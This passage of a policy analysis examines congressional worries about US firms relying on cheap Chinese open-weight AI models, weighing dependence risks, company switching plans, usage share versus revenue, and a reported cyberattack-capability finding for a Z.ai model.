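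The committees fear that America will come to depend on these models. The House Homeland Security Committee compares them to the Chinese network equipment that American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later spent $5 billion replacing. The committees note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Both chairmen are Republicans who want the United States to build its own open-weight alternative.

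The companies' answers suggest the dependence is weaker than the comparison implies. DoorDash said it could switch most of its uses to another model almost at once, although replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months. Anysphere told the committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". A company that has already downloaded a model can also keep running it if China stops releasing new ones, although the model would slowly become outdated.

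American companies also gain from using Chinese models. Anysphere said Composer 2 performed comparably to top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost, and SpaceX then bought the company for $60 billion, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. Kimi accounts for only part of that price, but it helped Anysphere compete. If national power comes from using AI widely, as supporters of the adoption thesis believe, cheap Chinese models strengthen the American economy. They harm the United States mainly by taking customers from American developers, or through any hidden flaws they carry.

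The committees also report that in September an American developer found that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, five months after that model's limited release. This finding covers one skill and does not show that the Z.ai model matched Mythos Preview overall. But if it is right, defenders had a shorter head start in that skill than Kimi K3's failures in July had suggested. The Z.ai model was free to download, so criminals could adopt it as easily as Airbnb adopted Qwen.

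### A majority of the tokens and a tenth of the revenue

Which country appears ahead in AI depends on whether one measures use or revenue. Uren reports that OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models, sent 60 per cent of its American token requests to open-weight models in August 2026, and that most of those models were Chinese. Yet China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

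Prices can explain much of the difference. Suppose all the open-weight models on OpenRouter were Chinese, all the others were American, and the American ones cost ten times as much per token, which is Graylin's estimate of the usual gap. American developers would then receive 40 × 10 = 400 units of money for every 60 spent on Chinese models, or 87 per cent of the total. With a price gap of 30 times, their share would be 95 per cent.

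OpenRouter probably exaggerates the Chinese share of paid use, because its customers like to compare models and many large companies buy directly from a developer instead. But it also misses companies that run open-weight models on their own servers, as Airbnb does. Prices per token are misleading too, because some models use many more tokens than others to do the same job. Kimi K3's cost per task, for instance, was about a third of Claude Fable 5's, so the saving was much smaller than 30-fold.

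Chinese developers earn some money from adoption. MiniMax gets roughly 70 per cent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, and Z.ai gets over 60 per cent from installing models on business customers' premises, according to Graylin. The House committees think Chinese developers have begun to charge more after attracting users with low prices. Higher prices would bring in revenue but weaken the main reason for choosing their models.

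The difference in revenue suggests that customers still think the best models are worth a high price for some of their work. Revenue also affects how long the lead lasts, because developers spend much of what they earn on computing power for the next model. Uren considers losing this revenue the larger danger for the United States, since Chinese models might win by being good enough and far cheaper. American developers could then be ahead in capability but lose the income they need to stay there.
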